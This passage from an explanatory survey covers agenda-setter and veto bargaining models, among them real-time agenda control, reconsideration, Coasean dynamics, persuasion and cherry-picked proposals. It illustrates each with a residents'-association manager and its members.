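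A commenter also suggests that Diffractor's rule would encourage agents to change their preferences before bargaining. A state that came to enjoy war, for example, could make attacking its best response. The commenter doesn't consider this a strong argument, since agents may have reasons to misrepresent or change their preferences under the CoCo value too.

Another suggestion is to use whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback. That is hard to find out if the parties always reach agreement, so the commenter proposes assuming that talks sometimes fail and using the observed consequences. If a party regularly made threats and then backed down, others could use that record to leave its threats out of the next bargain.

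## Repeated proposals and a default that moves

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter makes one proposal against one reversion point. An evolving default is a reversion point that each successful proposal replaces. For example, if a council passes a parking charge and returns to the issue next month, the new charge stays in force if the next proposal fails. A setter can therefore use an early vote to change what happens if a later proposal is rejected. An evolving default also gives responders a reason to refuse an offer that would leave them no worse off today.

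### Leading short-sighted voters

Suppose three voters and a setter, who cannot vote, share 100. Each voter has 33 and the setter has 1. The setter makes three proposals in turn, and the voters choose by majority between each proposal and the current division.

| Vote | Setter | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | |
| 1 | 32 | 34 | 34 | 0 | A and B |
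| 2 | 64 | 35 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| 3 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 2 | B and C |

Every proposal gives two voters a dollar more than they had, and they pass it without thinking about the next proposal. After three votes, each of them has lost more than $30.

McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) showed that a setter can use majority cycles like this to reach any outcome it wants when policies differ in more than one dimension. He generalised the theorem in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). A chain of majority votes leads from almost any policy to almost any other. The theorem requires only that preferences are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. The chain can end at a policy that everyone likes less than some other available policy.

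Such a chain may be long or hard to find. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move voters towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central. A bigger limitation is that McKelvey's model assumes that voters never look ahead.

### Voters who look ahead

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, compares several kinds of agenda control in an example with four policies. To make the example concrete, suppose the residents' association has an empty plot of land and three voting members, Dana, Eli and Fay. Only the manager can propose a use for the plot.

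| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Car park | Playground | Garden | Empty plot |
| Dana | Empty plot | Car park | Playground | Garden |
| Eli | Playground | Garden | Empty plot | Car park |
| Fay | Garden | Empty plot | Car park | Playground |

A majority prefers the garden to the empty plot, the playground to the garden, and the car park to the playground. If the members are short-sighted, the manager proposes the three uses in that order and gets his car park, although all three members would rather have left the plot empty.

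If the members look ahead and the manager announces the same three proposals in advance, Eli and Fay can see that the playground would lead to the car park. They both prefer the garden to the car park, so they vote the playground down and the garden stays.

The manager can improve on this list by proposing the playground first and the garden second. If the playground fails, the garden will beat the empty plot. Dana and Eli prefer the playground to the garden, so they pass the playground in the first vote, and the garden then loses to it.

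He can't get the car park with any fixed agenda. Shepsle and Weingast's *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981, published as an article in 1984) explains why, using the idea of covering. One policy covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every policy that beats it also beats the other. A setter with a fixed agenda can't get foresighted voters to adopt a policy that the initial default covers. The empty plot covers the car park because a majority prefers the empty plot, and the garden, the only option that beats the empty plot, also beats the car park. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, derived exact conditions for a policy to win when foresighted voters consider amendments one after another, and showed that being uncovered may not be enough.

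### Choosing proposals as the votes come in

A real agenda setter can usually wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. But the setter can then no longer commit in advance to a later proposal that it won't want to make when the time comes. Ali and colleagues call this arrangement real-time agenda control. Under it, the manager in the example gets his car park in three votes.

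The table shows where the process ends, depending on the default and on how many votes remain.

| Current default | One vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty plot | Garden | Playground | Car park |
| Garden | Playground | Car park | Car park |
| Playground | Car park | Car park | Car park |
| Car park | Car park | Car park | Car park |

The first column shows the ordinary setter model. At the last vote, the manager proposes his favorite of the options that beat the default.

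With two votes left and the plot still empty, the members know that a rejection now leads to the garden. The manager proposes the garden. If it passes, the last vote will replace the garden with the playground, which Dana and Eli prefer, so they vote yes.

With three votes left, the manager again proposes the garden. If the garden passes, the process ends with the car park, and if it fails, with the playground. Dana and Fay prefer the car park to the playground, so they vote for the garden and it passes.

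Dana has just voted to replace the empty plot, her first choice, with a garden, her last. If the plot is still empty at the last vote, Eli and Fay will put a garden there anyway, so her first vote is in effect a choice between a car park and a playground. Eli votes against the garden for the same reason, even though he prefers it to an empty plot. At the second vote, Fay helps to replace the garden, her favourite, with the playground, which she likes least.

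The three members would all gain if they promised each other to vote no every time and kept the promise, but Eli and Fay would both want to break it at the last vote. Ali and colleagues leave open how far organised voting blocs could reduce the setter's power.

The manager can also skip the intermediate steps and propose the car park at the first vote. It passes because a rejection would lead to the playground.

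The default does not have to move for the car park to win. Suppose the first proposal to pass is final, and the plot stays empty until then. The garden would pass at the last vote, so the playground would pass at the second, and so the car park passes at the first. Ali and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of policies, no ties and a known number of votes, the outcome is the same whether a passing proposal is final or becomes the new default.

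### When the setter gets its favourite policy

Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. In the example, the setter and a majority prefer the garden to the empty plot, the playground to the garden, and the car park to the playground. If a decision is manipulable and there are enough successive votes, the setter gets its favourite policy whatever the first default is. One vote fewer than the number of policies is always enough. If the decision is not manipulable, the setter never gets its favourite policy from some first defaults, however many votes there are.

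It can fail if the members' preferences change slightly. Suppose a majority now prefers the playground to both the car park and the empty plot, and the car park to the garden. If the plot were still empty at the last vote, the manager would propose the playground. Knowing this, the members refuse any proposal that would lead to the car park, and he ends up with the playground however many votes there are. He would do better if he could commit to proposing the garden last, because the members would then pass the car park at the first vote to avoid the garden.

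The maintenance budget from earlier is not manipulable either. Starting from $20,000, the manager can raise it to $80,000, but a majority then opposes any further increase, so more rounds of voting don't help him.

With three or more issues, the condition almost always holds if people judge a policy by its distance from their ideal point. At any policy other than the setter's ideal, some small changes trade one issue off against another and leave the setter almost exactly as well off. With three issues, these changes form a plane. The voters want to go in different directions on that plane, and unless four people's ideal points happen to lie in a single plane, some small change pleases a majority. The setter then adds an even smaller step towards its own ideal, which the same majority still accepts. With only two issues, the changes form a line, and no change along it can win if the current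 policy is already the median voter's favourite point on that line.

The result holds even if the voters nearly agree and the setter's ideal is far from theirs. Under a fixed agenda, by contrast, the final policy stays close to the first default, and gets closer as the voters' ideal points converge. But each step of the real-time argument may be tiny, so a setter who is far from the voters may need a great many rounds of voting.

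### Three votes to take everything

Dividing money takes far fewer proposals. Suppose the default gives the setter 10 and three voters 40, 30 and 20, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. The setter proposes to take the 40, then the 30, then the 20, and each proposal passes.

If the first proposal failed, the setter would still have two votes left, enough to take the 40 and the 30 from the two richest voters. Those two therefore get nothing whether they accept or refuse, and they vote yes. The third voter, who could have kept 20, is outvoted.

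In each round, the setter can take everything from the voters whose consent it doesn't need. If q of n voters must accept, there are n − q such voters, so the setter needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. The numbers of rounds for nine voters are as follows.

| Votes needed out of nine | Rounds that suffice for the setter to take everything |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 9 | No number is enough |

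Three rounds are enough for any rule that requires two-thirds or less. If the rule gives nobody a veto, n rounds are always enough, even if some voters count for more than others.

The argument depends more on how voters break ties than the basic model does. Romer and Rosenthal's setter could break a tie by offering a penny more, but here the voters know that the setter would take the penny back in a later round. If they break ties against the setter in early rounds and in its favour in the last two, it gets only 80 in the example. Ali and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a voter who is indifferent between two outcomes always breaks that tie the same way. They also show that when the possible divisions lie on a fine grid without ties, a setter with enough rounds gets almost everything.

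Any decision becomes a division problem if the setter can attach payments to it. The manager who is stuck at $80,000 could combine his budget with rebates for some members and surcharges for others, so that he would have something to offer a new majority in each round. His power comes from being able to offer rebates, even if no member ends up with one. If the setter can decide who pays for public projects and who benefits, it gets every project on the list, including those that cost more than they are worth, and the voters pay for all of them.

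Bundling issues helps the setter for a similar reason. A setter facing a decision on two issues may gain by adding a third, even if the default on that issue is already the setter's ideal, because the combined decision can be manipulable when the original one was not.

### Talks without a last round

The result is very different if the setter can always make another proposal. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong 2010) studies a legislature where each bill that passes becomes the default, which the same setter may then propose to change. After every vote, the session has a small chance of ending. Otherwise it continues until the setter can't or won't change the policy further.

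In their example, three legislators divide ten dollars, in whole dollars. The first is the setter and can vote, so needs support from one other legislator. The default gives them 3, 3 and 4. If there were only one round of voting, the setter would propose 7, 3 and 0, and the second legislator, who gets 3 either way, would accept.

When the setter can reopen the bill, the second legislator refuses a split of 7, 3 and 0. Once that split is the default, the third legislator has nothing to lose, and the setter can pass 10, 0 and 0 with his vote. She also refuses 5, 3 and 2, because the setter could follow it with 6, 2 and 2. Her 3 dollars are safe only if the third legislator also has 3, so she protects his share out of self-interest. The setter therefore gets no more than 4 dollars, in a split of 4, 3 and 3.

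With the same ten dollars and exactly two votes, the setter first proposes 7, 3 and 0. If this fails, the setter will pass the same division at the second vote, so the third legislator gets nothing either way and votes yes. The setter then takes the remaining three dollars at the second vote.

| Procedure | Setter | Second legislator | Third legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 7 | 3 | 0 |
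| Two votes, then a deadline | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No last vote | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Even if indifferent legislators voted no, the setter would get 6 with one vote and 9 with two, so the advantage of a second vote here does not come from their voting yes.

In the plot of land example, the manager gets only the garden if there is no deadline. A playground would not last, because he would then replace it with the car park, which Dana and Fay prefer to the playground. So Eli and Fay refuse to give up the garden for the playground. If the vote were the last, they could be sure that the playground was final. A deadline therefore helps the setter by removing the voters' fear that it will reopen a deal.

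Ali and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of policies and no ties, a setter never loses from having more rounds of voting before a deadline and never gains from having no deadline. A setter may therefore want to invent a deadline, for example by creating a sense of crisis or tying its proposal to a vote on the debt ceiling. The parties need not know the deadline from the start. When they are dividing money under a two-thirds rule or a weaker one, three rounds' notice is enough.

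Being able to reopen a bill can also reduce waste. Diermeier and Fong consider three legislators who share the cost of local projects equally and get nothing if no bill passes. A setter with one offer has to compensate only one of the others for the cost, so the setter ignores the third legislator's share. In their example, cost rises with the square of the amount produced, and the setter produces 50% more than the efficient amount, at 2.25 times the cost. A setter who can reopen the bill has to compensate both and chooses the efficient amount.

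The protection is more fragile than the ten-dollar example suggests. Diermeier and Fong note that their main results depend on indivisible units, though they think real programmes have a minimum unit too. They also mention other equilibria in which the setter randomises its proposals and eventually gets everything. Duggan and Ma describe a model by Kalandrakis with a perfectly divisible dollar and one permanent setter. In one equilibrium of that model, the setter takes the whole dollar from the second period on, however much the voters care about the future. So unlimited reconsideration can protect responders, but this depends on what they expect of each other.

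### When acceptance ends the talks

In Duggan and Ma's own model, the setter's power becomes extreme even though bargaining has no deadline. The setter makes every proposal, and the first one to pass is final. Until then, the original default stays in force and each voter receives her share of it.

Suppose the default gives the setter 40 and two voters 30 each, and the setter needs one of them. The setter offers z to one of the two, chosen at random, and nothing to the other. A voter who refuses keeps her 30 for one more period and then has an even chance of an offer. If δ is the weight she puts on the future, she accepts when

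z = (1 − δ) × 30 + δ × z/2,

which gives z = 30(1 − δ)/(1 − δ/2).

| δ | Offer to the chosen voter | Setter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 94.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 99.4 |

Patience hurts the voters here, though it usually helps a bargainer. A patient voter cares less about keeping her 30 for another period and more about the risk that the setter will choose the other voter next time. Duggan and Ma prove that, under any rule that doesn't require unanimity, the setter's share of the money approaches the whole as voters become more patient. With three or more issues, an odd number of voters and majority rule, policies also almost always approach the setter's ideal. When policies lie on a single line, repetition changes nothing, because the setter can't play one majority off against another.

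Unlike in Diermeier and Fong's example, a voter who accepts can keep what she accepted. Duggan and Ma warn that the two models are hard to compare because only one uses whole dollars. Still, with either a deadline or a rule that acceptance is final, a voter knows that the setter won't take back her share after she has helped it take someone else's.

### Policies that outlast the setter

In the examples so far, the same party makes every proposal. But many policies take effect immediately and remain in force for years, and in that time someone else may gain the right to propose.

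Changing proposers need not lead to equal shares. Kalandrakis's *A Three-Player Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Game* (2004) studies players who divide a new dollar in each period, with the last division as the default. Ali and colleagues cite it as a case where the proposer ends up with dictatorial power even though the proposer changes. If the last division was 100, 0 and 0 cents and the second player now proposes, the third would get nothing under the default, so he loses nothing by letting her take all 100. Whoever proposes in the next period can do the same. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, by contrast, a proposer had to offer a partner a share in return for a vote, because a rejection gave the partner another chance at the money.

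Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006) have proposers take turns in a known order for a fixed number of rounds. Diermeier and Fong compare that model with theirs for five legislators, each of whom wants a local project that all five would pay for. If there is only one vote, the setter needs two partners, so it includes its own project and the two cheapest others. If it can reopen the bill, it has to include three others, because the two legislators left out of a smaller deal would help it cancel its partners' projects. In Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo's procedure, only the last proposer's project survives. Giving more people the right to propose can therefore concentrate the gains, if everyone knows who will propose last.

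Mandatory spending in the US, which Bowen, Chen and Eraslan examined in 2014, is an example of a lasting default. A party that expects to lose the right to propose has a reason to want its programme in this form, because the next proposer would have to offer something to end it. If the programme needed a new vote every year, the next proposer could demand something in exchange for renewing it.

In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017) ask when a setter should hold back in the first period to have a useful default in the second. Their model has one setter and one responder with a veto, and either may be replaced in the second period by someone with different views.

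The association's default budget is $40,000. The median member wants $50,000 and the manager wants $90,000, so the manager can get $60,000 this year. This year's budget will be next year's default. By then the median member may want $60,000 or $40,000, and a frugal manager who wants $10,000 may have taken over. The table gives next year's budget, in thousands of dollars, for three choices this year.

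| Next year's manager and median member | If this year's budget is 40 | If it is 45 | If it is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager wants 90, median wants 60 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Manager wants 90, median wants 40 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Manager wants 10, median wants 60 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Manager wants 10, median wants 40 | 40 | 35 | 20 |

In the first row, a low budget this year leaves the median member dissatisfied, which lets the manager get a large increase next year. Suppose he is sure the first row applies, and his loss each year is the square of the budget's distance from $90,000. If both years matter equally, he takes the full $60,000 now. If next year matters three times as much, he proposes only $45,000 now and gets $75,000 next year.

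In the last row, he has a different reason to hold back. A high budget would annoy a frugal median member, and a frugal manager could exploit this to cut the budget to $20,000. In the middle two rows, next year's manager and median member want to move the budget in opposite directions, so whatever he gets this year will stay. If he expects such a deadlock, he should take as much as he can now.

News that next year's median member is more likely to want a high budget makes the first row more likely if he keeps his post, and the last row less likely if he loses it. By Buisseret and Bernhardt's formula, with these numbers, he asks for less this year only if his chance of keeping the post is above 62.5%. Otherwise the reduced risk of a deep cut matters more to him, and he asks for more.

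A frugal manager may do the reverse and offer an increase that he dislikes. If he keeps the budget at $40,000 and a generous manager and median member follow him, they will raise it to $80,000. If he first raises it to $50,000, they can raise it only to $70,000. Buisseret and Bernhardt see this logic in the Reform Act of 1867, by which a Conservative government in Britain extended the vote to working-class men. They quote historians who regard the act as an early concession to public opinion that postponed further reform for nearly 20 years.

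Their example of holding back comes from 1969, when a Labour government tried to limit the powers of the House of Lords. Michael Foot and other Labour members who wanted to abolish the Lords helped defeat the bill because they feared that a reformed chamber would have more legitimacy and last longer. Foot was voting on the bill rather than proposing it, so the case shows that politicians reason this way about defaults, but not that agenda setters do.

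In the main version of the model, the responder judges a proposal only by its immediate effect. A responder who looks ahead may refuse a policy she likes today, or accept one she dislikes, because of what it would allow next year.

The model also predicts that setters will propose their largest changes early in a term, when the next chance to revise policy is far off. Buisseret and Bernhardt report that members of the US Congress introduced about 35% of their bills in the first four months of each two-year session between 1974 and 2013, and almost 70% in the first year. This is weak support, since the number of bills doesn't measure how far they would move policy, and members also have reason to introduce bills early because a bill needs time to get through Congress before the session ends.

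## When preferences or proposals are hard to judge

So far, we have assumed that the manager of the residents' association knows what every member wants, and that the members know what each proposal would mean for them. In practice, he may have to guess how large a budget they will accept, and they may have to vote on something they can't evaluate, such as a contract full of technical detail. A setter who doesn't know the responder's preferences usually gets less, and the responder often gains. When the responder can't evaluate the proposal, both can end up worse off, even if the setter has found a deal that suits them both.

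### Asking for more and risking a refusal

Suppose the reversion is zero and the manager wants $90,000. He knows that the median member wants either $35,000 or $50,000, but not which. She will accept up to $70,000 in the first case and the full $90,000 in the second. Like the state that didn't know its rival's costs of war, he can make a safe offer of $70,000 or risk a refusal by proposing $90,000. If he values each extra dollar of budget equally, the larger offer is better when the chance that she wants $50,000 is above 70/90, or about 78%. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, gives the same rule for a setter with one offer, who compares the safe amount with the larger amount multiplied by its chance of passing.

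If the manager plays safe and proposes $70,000, a member who wants $50,000 benefits from his not knowing her ideal. She gets a budget $20,000 above it, rather than the $40,000 above it that he would have proposed had he known. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that when the setter always wants more, a responder does worst if the setter knows her preferences exactly, because he then leaves her no better off than if she had rejected the proposal. This isn't true for every member if the manager wants only $90,000. A member whose ideal is $85,000 would rather have a manager who knew it and proposed $90,000 than one who played safe with $70,000.

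If he asks for $90,000 and the member wants $35,000, she refuses and the budget is zero. Both would have preferred $50,000, for example.

The manager can reduce this loss by offering a choice. Kartik and colleagues let the setter offer a menu, and the responder picks one item or rejects them all. Suppose the menu is $10,000 or $90,000. A member who wants $50,000 is equally far from both, but we can assume she picks $90,000, since the manager could break the tie by lowering the smaller figure slightly. A member who wants $35,000 picks $10,000. The menu therefore gets him $90,000 whenever the greedy offer would have passed and $10,000 when it would have failed. The table shows his average budget in thousands of dollars.

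| Chance that she wants 50 | Safe offer of 70 | Greedy offer of 90 | Choice of 10 or 90 | If he knew her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 54 | 58 | 82 |
| 80% | 70 | 72 | 74 | 86 |
| 90% | 70 | 81 | 82 | 88 |

When the responder's ideal could be anywhere in a range, the best menu is often a range too. Suppose the median member's ideal is equally likely to be any figure from zero to $90,000, and the manager's loss is the square of the budget's distance from his own ideal. His best single offer is $60,000, which passes two-thirds of the time, so the average budget is $40,000. Although only he can propose, he does best by letting her choose any budget up to $90,000. She then picks her ideal, so nothing fails and the average budget is $45,000.

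To see why, suppose he removes the budgets between $30,000 and $50,000 from the menu. A member with an ideal between $30,000 and $40,000 now picks $30,000, and one with an ideal between $40,000 and $50,000 picks $50,000. If all these ideals are equally likely, the average budget stays the same but varies more, which he dislikes. If the lower ideals are more likely, the average also falls. Kartik and colleagues prove that offering the whole range is best if higher ideals are no more likely than lower ones across the range, or if the setter is sufficiently averse to risk. If higher ideals are more likely and he doesn't mind risk, he should offer only his own ideal, even though it will sometimes fail.

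In many cases between these extremes, the best menu lets the responder choose anything from a minimum up to the setter's ideal. For example, if the manager is sure that the median member wants at least $20,000, he should never let her choose less than $40,000, because she would accept $40,000 anyway. In an example with normally distributed ideals, the minimum rises as the uncertainty shrinks, until it reaches the offer he would make if he knew her ideal. But if moderate ideals are the least likely, the best menu may need a gap in the middle.

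The setter could also ask the responder what she wants before making an offer. In a model by Matthews (1989), the responder either threatens a veto and is offered a compromise, or signals that she will go along and is offered the setter's ideal. Kartik and colleagues point out that this amounts to a two-item menu. Under fairly general conditions, the best range is better than this menu for the setter on average, and at least as good for every possible responder.

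They also find that a setter should give the responder less choice when he expects her views to be close to his own. This reverses the usual advice about delegation, which is to give more freedom to people who share your goals. That advice assumes the other person knows something useful, whereas here the setter offers a choice only to avoid a veto.

### A setter who can't stop making offers

A manager whose greedy offer fails will want to try again. Suppose the median member, who again wants either $35,000 or $50,000, refuses $90,000. If the manager concludes that she wants $35,000, he then offers $70,000. A patient member who wants $50,000 can foresee this, so she also refuses $90,000 and waits for $70,000, which is closer to her ideal. The manager then can't do much better than $70,000, even if there is a 90% chance that she wants $50,000. If his $90,000 offer were final, he would average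 $81,000.

The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in 1972 about a monopolist who sells a durable good to customers who can wait for a lower price. Later work confirmed it for a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer will pay.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows that a setter bargaining over a policy can learn what the other side wants by leapfrogging, which means making a low offer first and a much higher one if it is refused. The manager starts with an offer just under $10,000. A member who wants $35,000 accepts, because she expects him to insist on $90,000 next, which she likes less than getting nothing. A member who wants $50,000 refuses, because $90,000 a little later is slightly better for her than the low offer now. After the refusal, he knows that she wants $50,000, so he has no reason to settle for less than $90,000,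 and she accepts it. If both are patient, he gets about as much as he would from the menu of $10,000 or $90,000.

Leapfrogging works with budgets because people who want a larger budget may dislike a very small one. A seller can't leapfrog with prices, since every buyer prefers a low price and would accept it.

In this example, the manager opens with the low offer only if he is more than 75% sure that she wants $50,000, because otherwise the menu isn't worthwhile. If he is very confident, he tries $90,000 first. She accepts that offer with some probability, and if she refuses, he chooses at random between leapfrogging and gradually lowering his demand.

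Ali, Kartik and Kleiner also study responders whose ideals can lie anywhere in a range. Under certain conditions, the setter in one equilibrium starts with a high proposal and quickly lowers it, so most responders get close to their ideals. In another, he first proposes no change, which ends the talks with responders who want little change. He then starts high with the rest and comes down only to the minimum he would have set in his best menu. Both patterns are rational for everyone involved, so the setter's power depends on which one the responder expects.

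When the median member's ideal is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $90,000, these expectations hardly matter, because even a manager who gives way does as well as one who offers the whole range. But if the ideal is more likely to be high and the manager would rather make a single demand for $90,000, being able to keep making offers can hurt him.

A manager can gain from making repeated offers even if each is lower than the last. Suppose he always wants more money, and the median member wants either $20,000 or $50,000. She would accept up to $40,000 in the first case and up to $100,000 in the second. If his first offer fails, he will offer $40,000. A patient member who wants $50,000 will therefore accept a first offer of up to about $60,000, since both amounts are $10,000 from her ideal. If there is a 30% chance that she wants $50,000, he averages about $46,000, compared with $40,000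 from his best single offer. If the chance is 80%, he averages about $56,000, which is less than the $80,000 he would average with a single offer of $100,000.

In Evdokimov's model, several voters each have some private information about how much spending is needed, and a stricter acceptance rule can help the setter. Suppose one member knows much more than the others, and her ideal is $50,000 if the building needs major repairs. If the rule requires one more yes vote, the manager's second offer might have to be $30,000 instead of $40,000. The informed member would then accept a first offer of up to $70,000 instead of $60,000, because refusing would lead to a budget further below her ideal. This works only if the members' ideals are moderately diverse, so that enough of the others would accept the higher budget.

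If the voters are equally well informed and at least two must accept, a patient setter may get as much as it would with full information. In the equilibrium where this happens, the voters together accept a policy that at least some of them would prefer to see rejected.

New York's school boards can still try again after a defeat. *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2022), an earlier version of this work, reports that each year between 2015 and 2019, voters rejected 0.7% to 2.4% of first proposals and 16.7% to 33.3% of revised ones. In the New York districts that Romer and colleagues studied in 1975–76, about a quarter of first votes failed. The recent boards seem to make safe offers, though these figures don't show how much more the voters would have accepted. Evdokimov predicts larger school budgets in New York than in New Jersey, where a contingency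 plan applies after the first defeat, but does not test this.

### Supplying information to win approval

Sometimes the responder doesn't know what she wants either, because it depends on facts that nobody has checked. The setter can then decide what to find out. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, study a setter who can commission any test but must report the result truthfully.

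We can apply one of their examples to the association by changing the scale. Suppose a failed vote leaves the budget at $60,000 and the manager wants $90,000. The median member's ideal budget depends on the state of the building and is equally likely to be any figure from $30,000 to $90,000. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the budget and their ideal. The median member therefore accepts an increase only if it is at least as close to her expected ideal as the reversion is. Without a survey, her expected ideal is also $60,000, so she refuses any increase.

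If she learns from a survey exactly what the building needs, his best single offer is $80,000. She accepts it if her ideal is at least $70,000, which happens a third of the time. He does better if the survey shows only whether the building needs at least $50,000. If it does, her expected ideal is $70,000 and she is just willing to accept $80,000, so the same proposal passes two-thirds of the time.

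She gains nothing on average from the vaguer survey, because the cases where she would want less than $70,000 cancel out those where she would want more. Kim and colleagues prove that no other test would serve the manager better. They also find that he should provide no information if she is certain to want an increase and only its size is in doubt. Persuasion helps him most when she initially expects to disagree with him.

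The manager must commit to the survey before he knows the result. If he already knew the state of the building and could only talk about it, he would always say it needed major repairs, and she would ignore him. Documents that he could show or withhold wouldn't produce the same result either. If they proved that she should want $85,000, he would show them and get $90,000 approved. She would therefore take his silence as a sign that the building needed less.

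### Why a good proposal can fail

In the examples so far, a responder who knows her own ideal can judge any proposal. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a responder who may be unable to. The setter sees a set of options, called a basket, and proposes one. The responder doesn't see the others.

Suppose the manager has eight bids for a new roof and proposes one to the treasurer, who can approve or refuse it. If she refuses, the old roof stays and both get a payoff of zero. Each bid gives the manager x and the treasurer 2 − x, where x is never negative, so a bid benefits both if x is below 2 and only the manager if x is above 2. The values of x are independent draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small values are common and large ones are rare. An average bid is therefore worth 1 to each of them, and about 86% of bids benefit both.

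If the treasurer could evaluate every bid, the manager would propose his favourite among those that benefit them both, and she would approve it. More bids would then only raise the chance that a good one was available.

If she can never evaluate a bid, he proposes the one with the highest x. With three bids, the highest x averages about 1.83, so she gains a little by accepting. With four, it averages about 2.08, and she does better by refusing. With eight, it averages about 2.72. Although nearly all the bids are good for her, the one he picks is bad for her on average.

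In the main case, which falls between these two, the treasurer has a one-in-four chance of being informed, meaning she can evaluate the manager's bid. The manager doesn't know whether she is informed. An informed treasurer accepts a bid if it benefits her and refuses it otherwise. Her decision is harder when she is uninformed.

If an uninformed treasurer always accepted, the manager's favourite bid would pass three-quarters of the time even if it harmed her. He would therefore propose it whenever it was worth more than four-thirds as much to him as his best mutually beneficial bid. For example, he would choose a harmful bid with x = 2.8 over a mutually beneficial one with x = 1.8, because 0.75 × 2.8 = 2.1, which is more than 1.8. He would propose harmful bids often enough that she would lose on average by accepting.

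If an uninformed treasurer always refused, no harmful bid could pass, so the proposer would offer a mutually beneficial one whenever he had one. But then she would do better to accept.

In the only equilibrium, the treasurer accepts about 17% of the time when she is uninformed. A mutually beneficial bid passes about 38% of the time, because an informed treasurer always accepts it, while a harmful bid passes about 13% of the time. So the manager proposes a harmful bid only if it is worth at least about three times as much to him as his best mutually beneficial one. He does this in 16% of cases and proposes a mutually beneficial bid in the other 84%. Overall, only 34% of proposals pass.

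The treasurer refuses so often because the harmful bids are very harmful. For her to be indifferent between accepting and refusing, harmful bids must hurt her, on average, about five times as much as good ones help her. Even when the proposer makes a bid that is good for her, he picks the one that leaves her the least.

The table compares this outcome with two others that Ali, Mihm and Siga calculate.

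| How the manager chooses the proposal | Manager's average payoff | Treasurer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Freely, in equilibrium | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| By a binding promise to propose a mutual gain if there is one | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| By a random draw from the eight bids | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The manager's payoff rises by about 55% if he lets chance pick the bid. A random draw is often worse for him than the bid he would have chosen, but it gives the treasurer no reason to be suspicious. A random bid is worth 1 to her on average, so she accepts whenever she is uninformed. The proposal fails only if chance picks a harmful bid and she happens to be informed, which is about 3% of the time. This works only if she knows the draw was random. If he could secretly redraw until he liked the result, she would have as much reason to be suspicious as if he had chosen the bid himself.

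More bids make the problem worse. As their number grows, the chance that he proposes a mutual gain approaches 100%, but the approval rate falls to 25% because only an informed treasurer approves. With many bids, he can nearly always find a mutually beneficial one with x just below 2. An uninformed treasurer then gains almost nothing from a good proposal, so even a tiny chance of a bad one makes her refuse.

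This extreme result holds only if there is no limit to how much a bid can be worth to the manager. If the best possible bid were worth three times as much to him as the best bid that also benefits the treasurer, an uninformed treasurer would still accept about one time in six.

Ali, Mihm and Siga see the same distrust in the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Critics suspected that Woodrow Wilson had designed the mutual defence clause to shift authority from Congress to the president. His refusal to rewrite it made them more suspicious. But senators also objected to the treaty's substance, so the case doesn't show how much the suspicion mattered.

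### Better-informed responders

Both sides can gain if the treasurer is more likely to be informed. According to the paper's formulas, raising that chance from a quarter to a half would double both payoffs and the share of proposals that pass. An uninformed treasurer would accept about 50% of the time instead of 17%.

The manager still proposes a harmful bid in 16% of cases, because his proposals must keep an uninformed treasurer indifferent between accepting and rejecting. But since she is more likely to catch a harmful bid, she can accept more often when uninformed without tempting him to propose harmful bids more often. An interest group may therefore have a reason to teach regulators about its industry, even though this helps them spot proposals that serve only the group.

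The manager stops gaining once the chance that the treasurer is informed reaches about two-thirds. From that point, she accepts every bid when uninformed, so raising the chance that she is informed only makes more of his harmful bids fail. Below that point, a better-informed responder also encourages a setter to put more effort into finding options, since more of his proposals will pass.

### Menus she can't read

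Suppose the manager must offer the treasurer two bids instead of one. If she can't evaluate them, she can only refuse both or pick one at random, whereas the responder in Kartik and colleagues' model of menus knows which item suits her. Requiring two bids can still help her, because the manager's second-favourite bid is usually less harmful to her than his favourite. If she is never informed, she accepts when he has up to six bids to choose from, compared with up to three when he proposes only one.

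With eight bids and a one-in-four chance that the treasurer is informed, however, the two-item menu reduces the approval rate from 34% to about 25%. When the manager could propose only one bid, he had to choose between pleasing an informed treasurer and exploiting an uninformed one. Now he can include a good bid for an informed treasurer and a harmful bid for an uninformed one. An uninformed treasurer refuses both because she might pick the harmful one. The requirement hurts the manager but helps the treasurer slightly, because she can find the good bid whenever she is informed.

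For large baskets, an uninformed treasurer accepts only if the menu contains more than about 37% of the available bids. Under the exponential distribution, the manager's favourite fraction b of the bids has an average x of 1 + ln(1/b), which is below 2 only if b is above 1/e. A shortlist of three from a large pool of candidates would be much too narrow.

### Setters who are too good at finding options

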